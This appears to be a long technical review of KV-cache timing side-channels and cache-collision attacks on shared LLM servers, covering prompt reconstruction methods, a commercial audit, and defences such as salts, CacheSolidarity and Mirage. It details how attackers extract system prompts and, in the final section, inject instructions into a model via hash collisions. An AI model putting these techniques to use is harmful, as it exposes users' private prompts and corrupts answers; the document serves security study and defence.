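The competitor is running a *membership test*, which checks whether one known text is in the cache. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, a personal blog post, obormot (2026) shows that one request per candidate text can be enough. One program, playing the victim, kept sending a 619-token system prompt to a vLLM server on a rented GPU, while another tried five candidates of nearly equal length. The exact match took 76 ms and the other four took 133 to 136 ms. One of those four named the right company but had the wrong escalation policy, and it was no faster than the unrelated texts. On the author's laptop, with a different engine, the match took 45 ms and the rest took 268 to 276 ms.

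One person made these measurements, using small models with little other traffic and the right answer already among the five candidates. The author built the tool to test managed providers but has published results only from the laptop and the rented GPU.

*Reconstruction* extends a partial guess piece by piece. It is possible because a prefix cache can reuse partial matches, so an attacker who has the first ten tokens right will reuse slightly more of the cache with the correct eleventh token than with a wrong one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, but an attacker who can check one position at a time needs at most 2 million tests. Using a language model to propose likely continuations reduces the number of tests much further.

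An attacker can check guesses one token at a time only if the cache can match single tokens, as SGLang's did in the experiments below. vLLM reuses only full blocks, of 16 tokens by default, so the attacker must guess all the unknown tokens in a block at once. Even with only four plausible tokens at each position, an unknown block could take 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) guesses, compared with 64 for a cache that matches token by token. Song and colleagues say that another group's later attack on vLLM worked only when the attacker knew the prompt's template. Knowing the template leaves fewer tokens to guess in each block.

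### What one measurement is worth

A standard score for such a test is its *advantage*, which is the probability that it returns "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability that it returns "cached" when the text isn't. The advantage is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that doesn't use the timing.

As a made-up example, suppose hits take 80 ms on average and misses 140 ms, and both vary around their average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 ms. The attacker answers "cached" whenever the reply takes less than 110 ms. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, then

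$$\text{advantage} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{110-80}{20}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{110-140}{20}\right) = 0.933 - 0.067 \approx 0.87$$

If the server is busy and the standard deviation rises to 60 ms, the same threshold gives

$$\Phi(0.5) - \Phi(-0.5) = 0.691 - 0.309 \approx 0.38$$

An advantage of 0.87 is less useful to an attacker who has many candidate texts. If only one of 1,000 texts is in the cache, the test will probably flag it, but it will also wrongly flag about 67 of the others.

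An attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a probe, because the first probe puts its own text in the cache. The second reading will usually be fast whether or not anyone else ever sent the text, so it gives the attacker no new information. This is why obormot tried each candidate only once. Averaging nine readings would divide the spread by three, and bring the busy server back to an advantage of 0.87, only if the readings were independent.

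An attacker can evict the probe from the cache with unrelated requests and try again, but this tends to evict the victim's text too. Repeated probing is therefore most useful against text that an application keeps resending, such as the system prompt at the front of every request. It is less useful against text that may be sent only once, such as a lawyer's contract.

### Reconstruction on test servers

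Song and colleagues targeted a system prompt so that they could repeat their measurements. They built a chatbot with a secret system prompt on an SGLang server and attacked it over a local network. The attacker could load the secret prompt into the cache by using the chatbot, and could also send text directly to the same engine. Between measurements, the researchers emptied the cache by sending unrelated requests. They compared the time for each guess with the time for a text that was almost certainly wrong, so that changes in the server's speed would affect both.

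A single comparison detected 88% of one-token hits and misclassified 10% of misses as hits. Combining ten comparisons raised the detection rate to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3%. A fine-tuned language model guessed the next token, needing an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. With ten comparisons per guess and two requests per comparison, recovering each token took about 111 requests.

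The attack mostly recovered the openings of prompts. It recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from the 100 most successful of 200 targets. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the language model's guesses, since the timing test was accurate enough to recover more. They trained that model on synthetic system prompts from the same collection as the targets, which probably made guessing easier than it would be against a real company's prompt.

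An attacker probing a semantic cache doesn't need the victim's exact words. A hit takes milliseconds, while a miss can take seconds. Researchers testing GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one trial and 95.4% after five. A hit reveals that somebody asked about roughly the same subject, which could be serious if the question linked a named person to an illness.

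*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers prompts from the order of replies, without measuring response times. It exploited a scheduling rule in SGLang called *longest prefix match*. When several requests were waiting, the engine first served those with the longest opening already in the cache. PromptPeek sent guesses that differed only in their last token, along with filler requests that kept the queue full. If one guess matched the victim's prompt, the engine served it before the others, and its reply came back out of turn. The rule was meant to avoid throwing away useful cache entries, and its designers had not treated reply order as a possible leak.

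On one A100 running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PromptPeek succeeded on 95% of prompts without background knowledge, though Wu, Zhang and colleagues count partial recoveries as successes. On average, it recovered 81% of the text. On the hardest set, 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace that were full of odd symbols and typos, it recovered 56 completely and 102 partly, and failed on 22.

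More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few were so hard that the average for whole prompts was between 126 and 212 guesses per token, depending on the dataset. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. An attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. All these counts exclude the filler requests, which outnumbered the guesses in these runs.

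PromptPeek's results held for up to about 200 simulated users. With more users, the recovered text was much shorter, because new requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory before the attack finished. The scheduling rule is also less common than the paper suggests. All ten engines that Sun and Xiao examined in 2026 admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default, so an attacker would have to rely on timing instead.

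### Better guesses make the attack cheaper

If most of an attacker's work goes into a few hard tokens, predicting those tokens better can greatly reduce it. In *OPTILEAK*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same kind of queue-order attack on their own SGLang server. They assumed the attacker knows the victim's field, as a dishonest employee using a hospital's own LLM service would.

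OptiLeak trains the guessing model in two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on text from the field. The second finds correct words that the model still ranks as unlikely and trains it to rank them above wrong guesses to which it gave high probability. For example, the model ranked "skin" 478th after "Patient presents". The table gives the results for the smallest model tested, which has 3 billion parameters.

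| Questions attacked | Requests per token, untrained model | After first stage | After both stages | Success within 1,000 requests, untrained → both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 41.99 | 26.37 | 21.60 | 37.3% → 55.3% |
| FinanceBench (company finances) | 240.81 | 20.81 | 19.29 | 2% → 90% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.50 | 220.85 | 208.72 | 3% → 31% |

The paper's headline improvement, 12.48 times fewer requests, was measured on FinanceBench. Nearly all of it comes from the first stage, ordinary fine-tuning. If anything, this makes the finding more worrying, because fine-tuning needs no special method. Larger guessing models did not consistently outperform the small one.

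Knowing the right field matters a great deal, because a model trained on finance questions needed 966.59 requests per token against PubMedQA, 54% more than a model with no training. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method would also work on vLLM, which they describe as matching the cache token by token. But vLLM's design document describes reuse in full blocks only, so the attack would probably need far more requests there unless the attacker already knew most of each block.

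### Caches that reuse text from the middle of a prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, documents usually come after instructions and conversation history that differ between users. An ordinary prefix cache can reuse a document only if all the text before it also matches, so an attacker who correctly guesses the document but not the preceding text still gets a cache miss. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that correctly guessing a 300-token document saved 17.68 ms when the preceding text matched and 0.06 ms when it didn't.

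Some newer systems, such as LMCache and CacheBlend, can reuse a document's tensors anywhere in a prompt. They can't just paste the tensors in, because those were computed for a different position and a different opening. They load whole chunks of a fixed size from the shared cache and recompute the tokens left over at the edge. If $L$ tokens have to be fitted into chunks of $B$ tokens, the delay is roughly

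$$\text{TTFT} \approx c + a\left\lfloor \frac{L}{B} \right\rfloor + b\,(L \bmod B)$$

where $a$ is the cost of loading one chunk, $b$ the cost of recomputing one leftover token and $c$ everything else. The delay climbs with each leftover token and drops back when a chunk is full, so it gives away how the text lines up with the chunks.

The SpliceLeak attack uses this pattern to work out the length of a victim's private opening, then uses delays at the edge of a chunk to guess its words from right to left. Sun, Liu and colleagues report a timing difference of 104 ms, as few as 63 requests per token, and success rates of up to 100% on vLLM with LMCache. These are best-case figures, and the 100% applies to structured templates and searches over a limited set of possibilities. The evidence is stronger for the general lesson that a private opening protects users of an ordinary prefix cache from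 these attacks, but that this protection may disappear when an operator adds a cache that reuses text from the middle of a prompt. The proposed fix pads text to whole chunks and makes the work at chunk edges take constant time.

### The audit of commercial services

The researchers ran all of these reconstructions on servers they had set up themselves. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the response. For comparison, they timed responses to fresh random prompts, which had a negligible chance of matching anything in a cache.

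The researchers collected 250 response times for prompts meant to hit the cache and 250 for prompts meant to miss it, then tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. To avoid false accusations, they reported caching only if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44 on the chat services.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers. At seven of them, one customer's prompt could produce a cache hit for an unrelated customer: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search, but not the chat model tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said. DeepSeek's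 usage figures showed cache hits, confined to one user as documented, but the hits were not measurably faster than misses.

In the audit, Gu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's embedding model reused work when two texts had the same beginning and different endings. Such reuse requires each token to attend only to earlier ones, so they concluded that the model was a decoder-only Transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. An attacker can learn this using only their own account, so separating customers' caches wouldn't prevent it.

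The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding service before the paper was published.

In 2026 OpenAI still shares caches within an organisation, while Anthropic's direct API now limits sharing to a workspace. The 2024 results are poor evidence of how the smaller hosts run their caches today. Operators who host models themselves have to choose a limit, because obormot reports that vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorRT-LLM and LMCache all identify cached text by its tokens alone by default. Tinfoil (2026), an inference provider, warns that any user of a service with a shared cache can exploit the timing, and recommends salting.

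Song and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as susceptible. This conflicts with the audit less than it seems to, because their attacker may be another user of the victim's application, whose requests use the same API key.

### How far this threatens real users

Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts, rather than just detect shared prefixes, but failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token over a commercial API, and a single wrong token invalidates every later guess. They thought the simulated attacks published by then were unlikely to pose a real threat to privacy, but expected prompts that add a few private details to a known template to be easier to extract. PromptPeek's fitness example and OptiLeak's gains both support that expectation, though neither shows that extraction works on a public service.

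Random routing weakens the attack. Suppose a service runs $k$ engines with separate caches and sends each request to one at random. If only one engine holds the victim's text, the probe reaches it with probability $1/k$ and otherwise produces an ordinary cache miss. The advantage falls from $A$ to $A/k$. With 20 engines, the quiet server's advantage of 0.87 drops to about 0.04. This may explain why Gu and colleagues had to send the first prompt 25 times before they detected sharing in the OpenAI and Azure embedding services. Cache-aware routing removes this obstacle by sending the probe to the engine that has the matching text. A cache pool shared by all engines also removes it, because any engine can then use the victim's cached text.

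The attacker also has to finish before the victim's prompt leaves the cache, and commercial services keep prompts cached for between about five minutes and 24 hours. At Song and colleagues' 111 requests per token, an attacker limited to 60 requests a minute, a figure chosen only for illustration, would need about 62 hours to recover a 2,000-token prompt. At OptiLeak's best rate, the same prompt would take nearly 11 hours, and a 20-token secret inside a known template would take six and a half minutes. In an engine that discards the least recently used blocks first, correct guesses delay the removal of the recovered part of the prompt, but not of the rest.

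Users are most at risk if they share a cache with strangers and either send short secrets within otherwise predictable text or send text the attacker already has in full. Testing whether someone has submitted a known document, such as a contract, takes one request, provided it reaches the engine that holds the cached text before the engine evicts it. Reconstructing a long, unusual prompt on a busy public service appears impractical on current evidence.

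None of these studies describes anyone using cache timing against real users. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a single membership test looks like an ordinary request and the victim sees no effect. Reconstruction is easier to spot because it produces hundreds or thousands of requests with the same opening and slightly different endings. obormot suggests that providers watch for this pattern, but notes that a well-resourced attacker could spread the requests over many keys and a longer period.

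## Defences against cache timing and what they cost

A provider can defend against cache timing by restricting which cached blocks a customer may reuse, changing when replies leave the service, or responding once it suspects that someone is probing. Sun and Xiao sort the published defences by these three approaches. Several defences combine them, but a cache salt only restricts reuse.

### Cache salts and the reuse they give up

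vLLM introduced its salt after a 2025 security advisory, CVE-2025-46570, warned about timing leaks from shared prefix caches, according to Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*. The salt changes every block hash in a prompt, so if the lawyer's requests carry one salt and the competitor's another, their copies of the contract have no hashes in common. The competitor's upload takes the full prefill time whether or not the lawyer ever sent the contract.

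The operator has to set the salt, because a client that could choose its own might choose someone else's. KVGov, a defence that Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes, computes the salt from the customer's authenticated ID and a secret kept on the server:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{secret},\ \text{customer ID})$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, so nobody can compute its result from the ID alone. Computing it adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request.

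Salting protects text that vLLM's 16-token blocks leave exposed. Addagada estimates that each unknown block has about 10⁸³ possibilities, which makes free text hopeless to reconstruct, but an attacker can still use one request to test for a particular account number in a known form. If each customer has a separate salt, neither attack can produce a hit on another customer's blocks. Salting doesn't protect a semantic cache, because the cache matches questions by meaning and a salt doesn't change what they mean. The operator has to give each customer a separate index instead.

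KVGov's evaluation adds little to this argument. In 1,000 simulated trials, attacks always succeeded without the defence and never with it, but Addagada acknowledges that both results follow from how the simulation works. In tests on a real GPU, which measured the leak itself, a prompt with a 2,119-token shared opening took 149.6 ms to produce its first token without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. KVGov also has a scheduler that gives customers with more valuable data a larger share of a limited number of audits. In a model of ten customers, this lowered an attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits.

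The main drawback of a salt is that it prevents cache reuse between customers, and how much it prevents depends on how much text their prompts have in common. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that reuse rates between users were 9%, 25% and 63% in three collections of prompts. Giving every user a separate cache raised the time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang measured a 44% to 46% increase in median TTFT on a 14-billion-parameter model.

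Giving each user a different salt also increases memory use. The 500 conversations in the earlier example would again need 131 GB for separate copies of the same system prompt.

Addagada proposes leaving a shared template unsalted and starting the salt at the first block where customers' prompts differ, which could keep much of the reuse. With a 2,000-token template and 119 private tokens, this would save an estimated 93% as much time as full sharing. The estimate is an extrapolation from the GPU measurements. vLLM has no setting for where the salt begins.

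Addagada argues that the unsalted part reveals nothing, because every customer's prompt contains it. This is true among users of one application, but outsiders who share the cache could still test for the template, and a company may consider its system prompt confidential.

### Sharing only some of the blocks

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, is designed to separate private text from harmless text. The engine marks every new block as private to the user who created it. A background process then checks the text in up to three stages: fixed patterns for data such as e-mail addresses and ID numbers, a small language model, and a large model for cases that remain doubtful. Blocks that pass become available to everyone. A monitor tracks how users reuse them and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing.

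Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV reduced the time-to-first-token (TTFT) overhead by up to 40.58% compared with full isolation and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. SafeKV's code isn't public, so Pennas and colleagues wrote their own version to test how well it protects people. Their version secured 96.95% of prompts across four datasets, but it missed sentences such as "I work in the only bakery in the city", which can identify someone without containing a name or a number.

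The checks also take time, 1.8 seconds on average when the small model has to run. No other user can reuse a block until its check is complete, and on a busy server the engine may evict the block before then. When the small model shared a GPU with the main model, the delays and the lost memory made SafeKV slower than CacheSolidarity, the defence that Pennas and colleagues were proposing. The gap narrowed when the checks ran on a separate GPU. The speed comparison needs some caution because a rival team wrote the version of SafeKV used in the test.

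CacheSolidarity ignores the meaning of the text and keeps track of who reuses it. Each block carries the ID of the user who created it and a flag. Suppose a support application starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by the customer's name:

1. Ana's request creates blocks for the instructions and for her name.
2. Ben's request reuses the instructions. The engine flags the last block he shares with Ana, because a second user has now reached it.
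3. An attacker guesses Ana's name. The engine reuses the instructions, reaches the flag and finds that the next block belongs to Ana. It recomputes everything after the flag, so a correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.

Ana can still reuse all her own blocks. In tests with ten users and 1,000 requests, Pennas and colleagues found up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with full isolation. On average, performance was within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. An extra component switches the protection off when hits and misses take about the same time, as they may under heavy load.

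CacheSolidarity secured 96.12% of prompts, almost the same share as SafeKV. It fails if the secret is in the first block, which has no earlier block to flag, or if the attacker's first guess is right and no other user has triggered a flag. Pennas and colleagues consider both cases rare. In their simulation, where a language model filled in missing private details, the first guess was right for 3.24% of prompts on average.

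That average is a poor guide to the risk from the competitor with the draft contract, who already has the whole text and needs only one try. If the contract comes after instructions that many users share, a flag at the end of the instructions will probably stop the test. If the lawyer sent the contract through an API with no shared text before it, there is no flag, and the competitor's first upload gets a cache hit.

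### Delaying the replies to suspected probes

Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, leaves the whole cache shared and detects reconstruction by looking for many different continuations of the same opening from one user.

Mirage keeps a separate score for each user on each sensitive opening. Every new continuation adds 1, repeats add nothing, and the score decays by 0.5% per second. A score above 1 puts that opening into lockdown for the user. By default, the first continuation gets a normal reply and a second one soon afterwards triggers the lockdown. After two quick probes, the score takes about 138 seconds without further probes to fall back to 1. Mirage pools all anonymous traffic into one score, so an attacker can't reset the score by opening a new connection.

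During lockdown the GPU works at full speed, but the gateway holds back the finished tokens. If $a_i$ is the time at which token $i$ reaches the gateway, counted from the request's arrival, the gateway sends it at

$$e_i = a_i + \max(0,\ \tau - a_1)$$

where $\tau$ is a target close to the slowest 3% of recent cache misses for prompts of that length. All tokens get the same delay. If the gateway held only the first one, the next few would pile up behind it and leave in a burst, which would reveal the trick. The gateway also shuffles replies to several probes under the same opening, to stop attacks like PromptPeek that use the order of replies.

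Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks against several defences. These are the success rates on the 14-billion-parameter model with the largest number of guesses they allowed:

| Defence | One token, from timing | A name and an illness, from timing | One token, from reply order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Cache salt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
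| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

On this evidence, Mirage is about as safe as a salt and slows ordinary users down much less. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate user's first request with a sensitive opening took 150 ms with Mirage and 149 ms without any defence. The same request took 418 ms during an attack. At high load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches. A version for semantic caches reduced an attacker's accuracy in detecting whether someone had asked about a topic from 99.2% to between 47% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

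Yan and Zhang deliberately let the first probe get a normal reply, reasoning that a single probe can't recover a long unknown text. That is correct, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who already has one complete candidate and wants to confirm it. The operator can set the number of probes allowed without delay to zero, but then every sensitive request waits as if it had missed the cache, and the legitimate user's wait rises from 150 ms to 417 ms.

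### Where the saved time goes

All these evaluations test for the leak in the replies to the attacker's probes, whereas Sun and Xiao looked at the other requests waiting behind a probe.

Take an engine whose steps last 150 ms and have room for one request each. A probe is at the front of the queue, with ten more requests behind it. If the probe misses the cache, it uses the first step, and the request in place $i$ behind it finishes at

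$$150 \times (i+1)\ \text{ms}$$

which is 300 ms for the first and 1,650 ms for the tenth. If the probe hits and needs practically no work, that request finishes at

$$150 \times i\ \text{ms}$$

so the first is done at 150 ms and the tenth at 1,500 ms. Every one of the ten finishes 150 ms earlier. The gain would be 15 ms each if the ten had to divide the saved step among them. But each request waits for all the work in front of it, and for each of them that work is now one whole step shorter. The same thing happens in a shop when the person at the front of the queue leaves and everyone else moves up a full place.

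On an idle vLLM server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. Even a 16-token hit can have a large effect, because the engine works in whole steps. If the waiting requests exactly fill their steps, 16 extra tokens at the front push the end of each request into the next step. In that case, a 16-token hit made seven of eight waiting requests finish 156 to 162 ms earlier. The probe's own response time was almost useless for detecting the hit, with an advantage (the gap between correct and false "cached" answers) of 0.07, compared with 0.987 for the timing of the waiting requests.

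An attacker can supply the waiting requests as well as the probe, and the waiting requests can contain random text unrelated to the victim's. On a busy server, response times vary too much to compare directly, so Sun and Xiao counted engine steps instead. Requests that finish prefill in the same step get their first tokens together, so an attacker can tell where one step ends and the next begins.

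To test this under realistic conditions, Sun and Xiao replayed a 2023 trace of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service on one vLLM engine running Llama-3.1-8B. At loads up to half the engine's capacity, a single test detected whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was cached with an advantage of 0.98 or more. For the 1,024-token text under load, the probe's own TTFT gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. In a first run, the advantage on 256-token texts was only 0.50 to 0.94 because of a flaw in the test's design. Sun and Xiao corrected the flaw before the second run and then repeated the experiment with every setting frozen.

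Only one of 782 trials without a cache hit produced a false positive. Even so, the statistical bounds show only that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is.

Several conditions weaken the attack. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the engine had sometimes evicted the victim's blocks before the test. This happened in up to 32% of trials when the cache was nearly full. The attacker also needs a short interval with few other requests, and each test takes a burst of 20 to 176 requests on a loaded server.

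Short texts are harder to detect under load, and the minimum detectable length grows with the number of tokens an engine handles per step. On a GPU where vLLM's default is 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, a text of 1,024 tokens gave an advantage of at most 0.45. Routing that ignores the cache also makes detection harder. With four engines and such a router, one test of a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11, and sending a test to every engine raised this to between 0.34 and 0.41. This routing also spreads honest customers' requests across engines, so those customers lose cache hits in the same proportion.

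Sun and Xiao tested no commercial service. Under load, their method confirms known texts and doesn't reconstruct unknown ones.

### The defences against requests behind the probe

Gu and colleagues, in their audit of commercial APIs, suggested delaying hits until they look like misses, noting that the provider would still save GPU time. Nobody had published an implementation, so Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect one, in which the reply to the probe reveals nothing. Their method doesn't use that reply. It detects hits from the GPU time the provider still saves, so its advantage stayed at 0.96 to 0.99 on idle vLLM and SGLang servers.

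Random delays on every reply do hide the effect if they are large enough. Addagada had found that noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms cut the success of a simulated timing attack to below 1%. But the attacker can compare the average time of several requests ahead of the probe with the average of several behind it, and averaging removes much of the noise. For a shift of $s$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $k$ requests in each group, Sun and Xiao prove that the advantage is at least

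$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right) - 1$$

if the engine's own variation is negligible. In the toy queue $s$ is 150 ms. With 20 ms of noise and a single request in each group, the advantage is at least 0.99. With a full second of noise and eight requests in each group, it is still about 0.12.

In experiments with another common type of random delay, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the shift before the advantage fell to 0.1. That meant adding between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to every reply, including those that did not involve the cache. At the upper end, users lose far more time to the delay than the cache saves them.

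Restricting what customers share limits which texts an attacker can test, but the shared texts remain exposed. Sun and Xiao didn't run SafeKV, but they argue that blocks it judges harmless are as easy to detect as before, and that harmless text can reveal something private through how it got into the cache. In one test, a victim asked questions of an application that searched 48 Wikipedia articles. The articles are public, but the passage the application fetched depended on the question. An attacker who knew the time of the question picked the right passage out of four in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half load.

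They did run CacheSolidarity's own code, after fixing a bug that left old flags on reused blocks. The first hit by another customer was detectable with an advantage of about 0.98, in line with the gap Pennas and colleagues describe. The flags were a second leak, because where a victim's request leaves a flag determines how much of a later request the engine will reuse. An attacker could detect this with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

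Blocking an account after suspicious traffic comes too late if the attacker needs only one test. A provider could look for bursts of long prompts that ask for very short outputs, but some honest customers send batches of long documents and ask for a one-word classification of each. An attacker could make a test look like such a batch.

Sun and Xiao neither cite nor test Mirage, so no experiment shows whether its near-zero attack success rates would hold against their method. It is a fairly direct inference that they would not. Mirage delays the reply at the gateway while the GPU moves on to the next request, so the requests behind a probe can still finish early. Those requests need not share the probe's opening, so Mirage would have no basis for grouping them with it.

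Mirage's strictest configuration monitors every request to a service, so it might change the outcome, because the waiting requests could themselves trigger a lockdown. But the gateway adds no delay to a reply that is already later than the target, so a request far back in a long queue would probably still show the shift. Yan and Zhang's figures are still good evidence about the three attacks they ran.

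### How much a customer can gain at a given level of leakage

The failures of these defences have a common cause, which Sun and Xiao turn into a proof. Suppose a provider guarantees that no customer within the rate limits can detect whether one other account sent a given text with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Ana benefits from the cache because $k$ other accounts have sent a text that she also uses. Now replace that text with random tokens in the requests of one of those accounts. By the guarantee, the probabilities of everything Ana observes change by at most $\varepsilon$. Do the same for the second account, and they change by at most another $\varepsilon$. After $k$ replacements, nobody else has sent the text and Ana's benefit is gone, yet what she observes has changed by at most $k\varepsilon$. Therefore

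$$\text{Ana's average benefit} \le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the range of whatever measures the benefit.

For example, suppose the benefit is a shorter wait and requests time out after 10 seconds, so $R$ is 10,000 ms. If five other accounts have sent the contract and the provider limits $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, Ana's average wait can fall by at most 50 ms. The earlier estimate for a cached 100,000-token contract was a saving of more than 4 seconds, so the provider would have to withhold nearly all of that saving from her.

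The bound is much looser for text that many accounts send. With 1,000 accounts and the same $\varepsilon$, it allows a benefit of up to 10 seconds, which is no restriction. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the benefit is zero however many accounts have sent the text. The same rule applies to Mirage, so if a first visitor gets a reply in 150 ms instead of 417 ms because someone else's text was in the cache, some customer can detect that text to some degree.

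The proof applies to customers who stay within their rate limits. It assumes that the victim's later behaviour doesn't reveal the secret, for instance through shorter follow-up requests, and that the time a step takes depends only on the number and length of its requests. The second assumption excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack worked on the one that Sun and Xiao tried.

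A provider can eliminate the leakage and still save computation by sharing a cache between customers. Sun and Xiao describe an engine that simulates a schedule in which no request hits another customer's cache entries. The engine skips the cached work but holds each reply until the time set by the simulated schedule. To customers, the service behaves as if it had no shared cache, while the provider gets idle GPU time, which may reduce its electricity bill.

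This design needs a single engine, very precise timers and replies that don't depend on the other requests in the batch, which the version of vLLM they used couldn't guarantee. The provider also knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to lengthen every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. In their example of a fully loaded engine, this padding used up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precise the estimate was.

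Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, and say that a provider that shares caches more widely should make the wider sharing an explicit option and state what it leaks. The loss of speed depends on how the domains are drawn. A company whose employees may see one another's prompts can use one salt for all of them and keep most of its cache reuse. A relay with thousands of strangers behind one account needs a salt for each customer and will lose much more reuse. An operator could reasonably leave a published template unsalted, since an attacker gains very little by learning that somebody used it.

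## False cache entries that change other users' answers

The timing attacks described so far do not change users' answers, because the cache still gives each request an entry that belongs to it. If an attacker can make the cache treat two different requests as the same, a later user gets an answer that depends on the attacker's text.

### From a request to a cache key

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues compare the caches in ten serving frameworks and describe them all with one formula:

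$$k = H(S(d, m),\ \text{id})$$

Here $d$ is the input, such as a text or an image, and $m$ is the metadata needed to read it correctly, such as an image's width and height. The function $S$ *serialises* both into one string of bytes. $H$ turns those bytes into the key $k$, and id is a namespace, such as a tenant's ID. If a stored key matches $k$, the cache returns whatever it holds under that key. In a semantic cache, $H$ is an embedding model, and two keys match if they are close enough.

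The paper gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. Serialisation must be sound, so that two inputs produce the same bytes only if they are equivalent. If $S$ leaves something out, two different images can get the same key even with a perfect hash function.
2. Different namespaces must produce different keys. Otherwise one tenant's false entry reaches the others. A genuine entry can do harm too. If a semantic cache has stored the answer to Ana's question "When will my order arrive?", Ben may ask the same thing and get Ana's delivery date.
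3. The hash must resist collisions, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same key. If it doesn't, the cache returns state computed from a different prompt.
4. Retrieval must be safe, so that the cache returns a value only for a match that also meets the other three conditions. A semantic cache breaks this rule whenever two questions look alike but need different answers.

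### Two prompts with the same hash

vLLM's chained block hashes can take far fewer values than there are possible prompts, so some prompts must share a hash. This almost never happens by accident. A cache of 50,000 prompts with 400 tokens each holds 1.25 million block hashes, and if each hash has 64 bits, the chance that any two agree is about one in 24 million.

An attacker can also cause collisions deliberately. Many engines used *non-cryptographic* hash functions, which are fast and spread ordinary data evenly but aren't designed to resist a deliberate search for collisions. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function. Python mixes a random value into its hashes of strings to make deliberate collisions harder, but it doesn't do this for integers, and token IDs are integers. From Python 3.12 on, every vLLM server that used this scheme computed the same hashes for the same tokens, so an attacker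 could find a collision on their own machine and use it against any of those servers.

Wu, Ying and colleagues found that five of the seven surveyed frameworks with a prefix cache were vulnerable to such collisions: vLLM, LMDeploy, AIBrix, Alibaba's rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI. SGLang was not vulnerable because its radix tree uses no hash.

In tests on vLLM 0.6.4, finding a collision took about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores and cost about $0.05, and the colliding prompts hit the cache every time. One test replaced a block of a long system prompt modelled on the one xAI has published for Grok. The model's later replies reflected an instruction that the genuine prompt didn't contain.

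When the model uses a false cache entry, it computes attention with a query from the last token of the victim's real prompt but with some keys and values from the attacker's text. The result is neither the answer to the victim's prompt nor the answer to the attacker's. The victim's prompt reaches the server intact, so a log of incoming prompts would not reveal the problem.

The attacker has to share a cache with the victim, know the exact opening of the victim's prompt, and store the false block before the genuine one is cached. If the genuine block is already there, the attacker's request reuses it and stores nothing new. This protects popular system prompts most of the time, because frequent use keeps them in the cache. But several chat platforms put the date in their system prompts, so the engine must store part of the prompt again every day.

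A collision can also occur inside a single prompt if a later block has the same hash as an earlier one. The engine then loads the earlier block's state in place of the later block's, so the model never processes the later block's contents. In the researchers' test, an automated code reviewer missed a malicious package for this reason.

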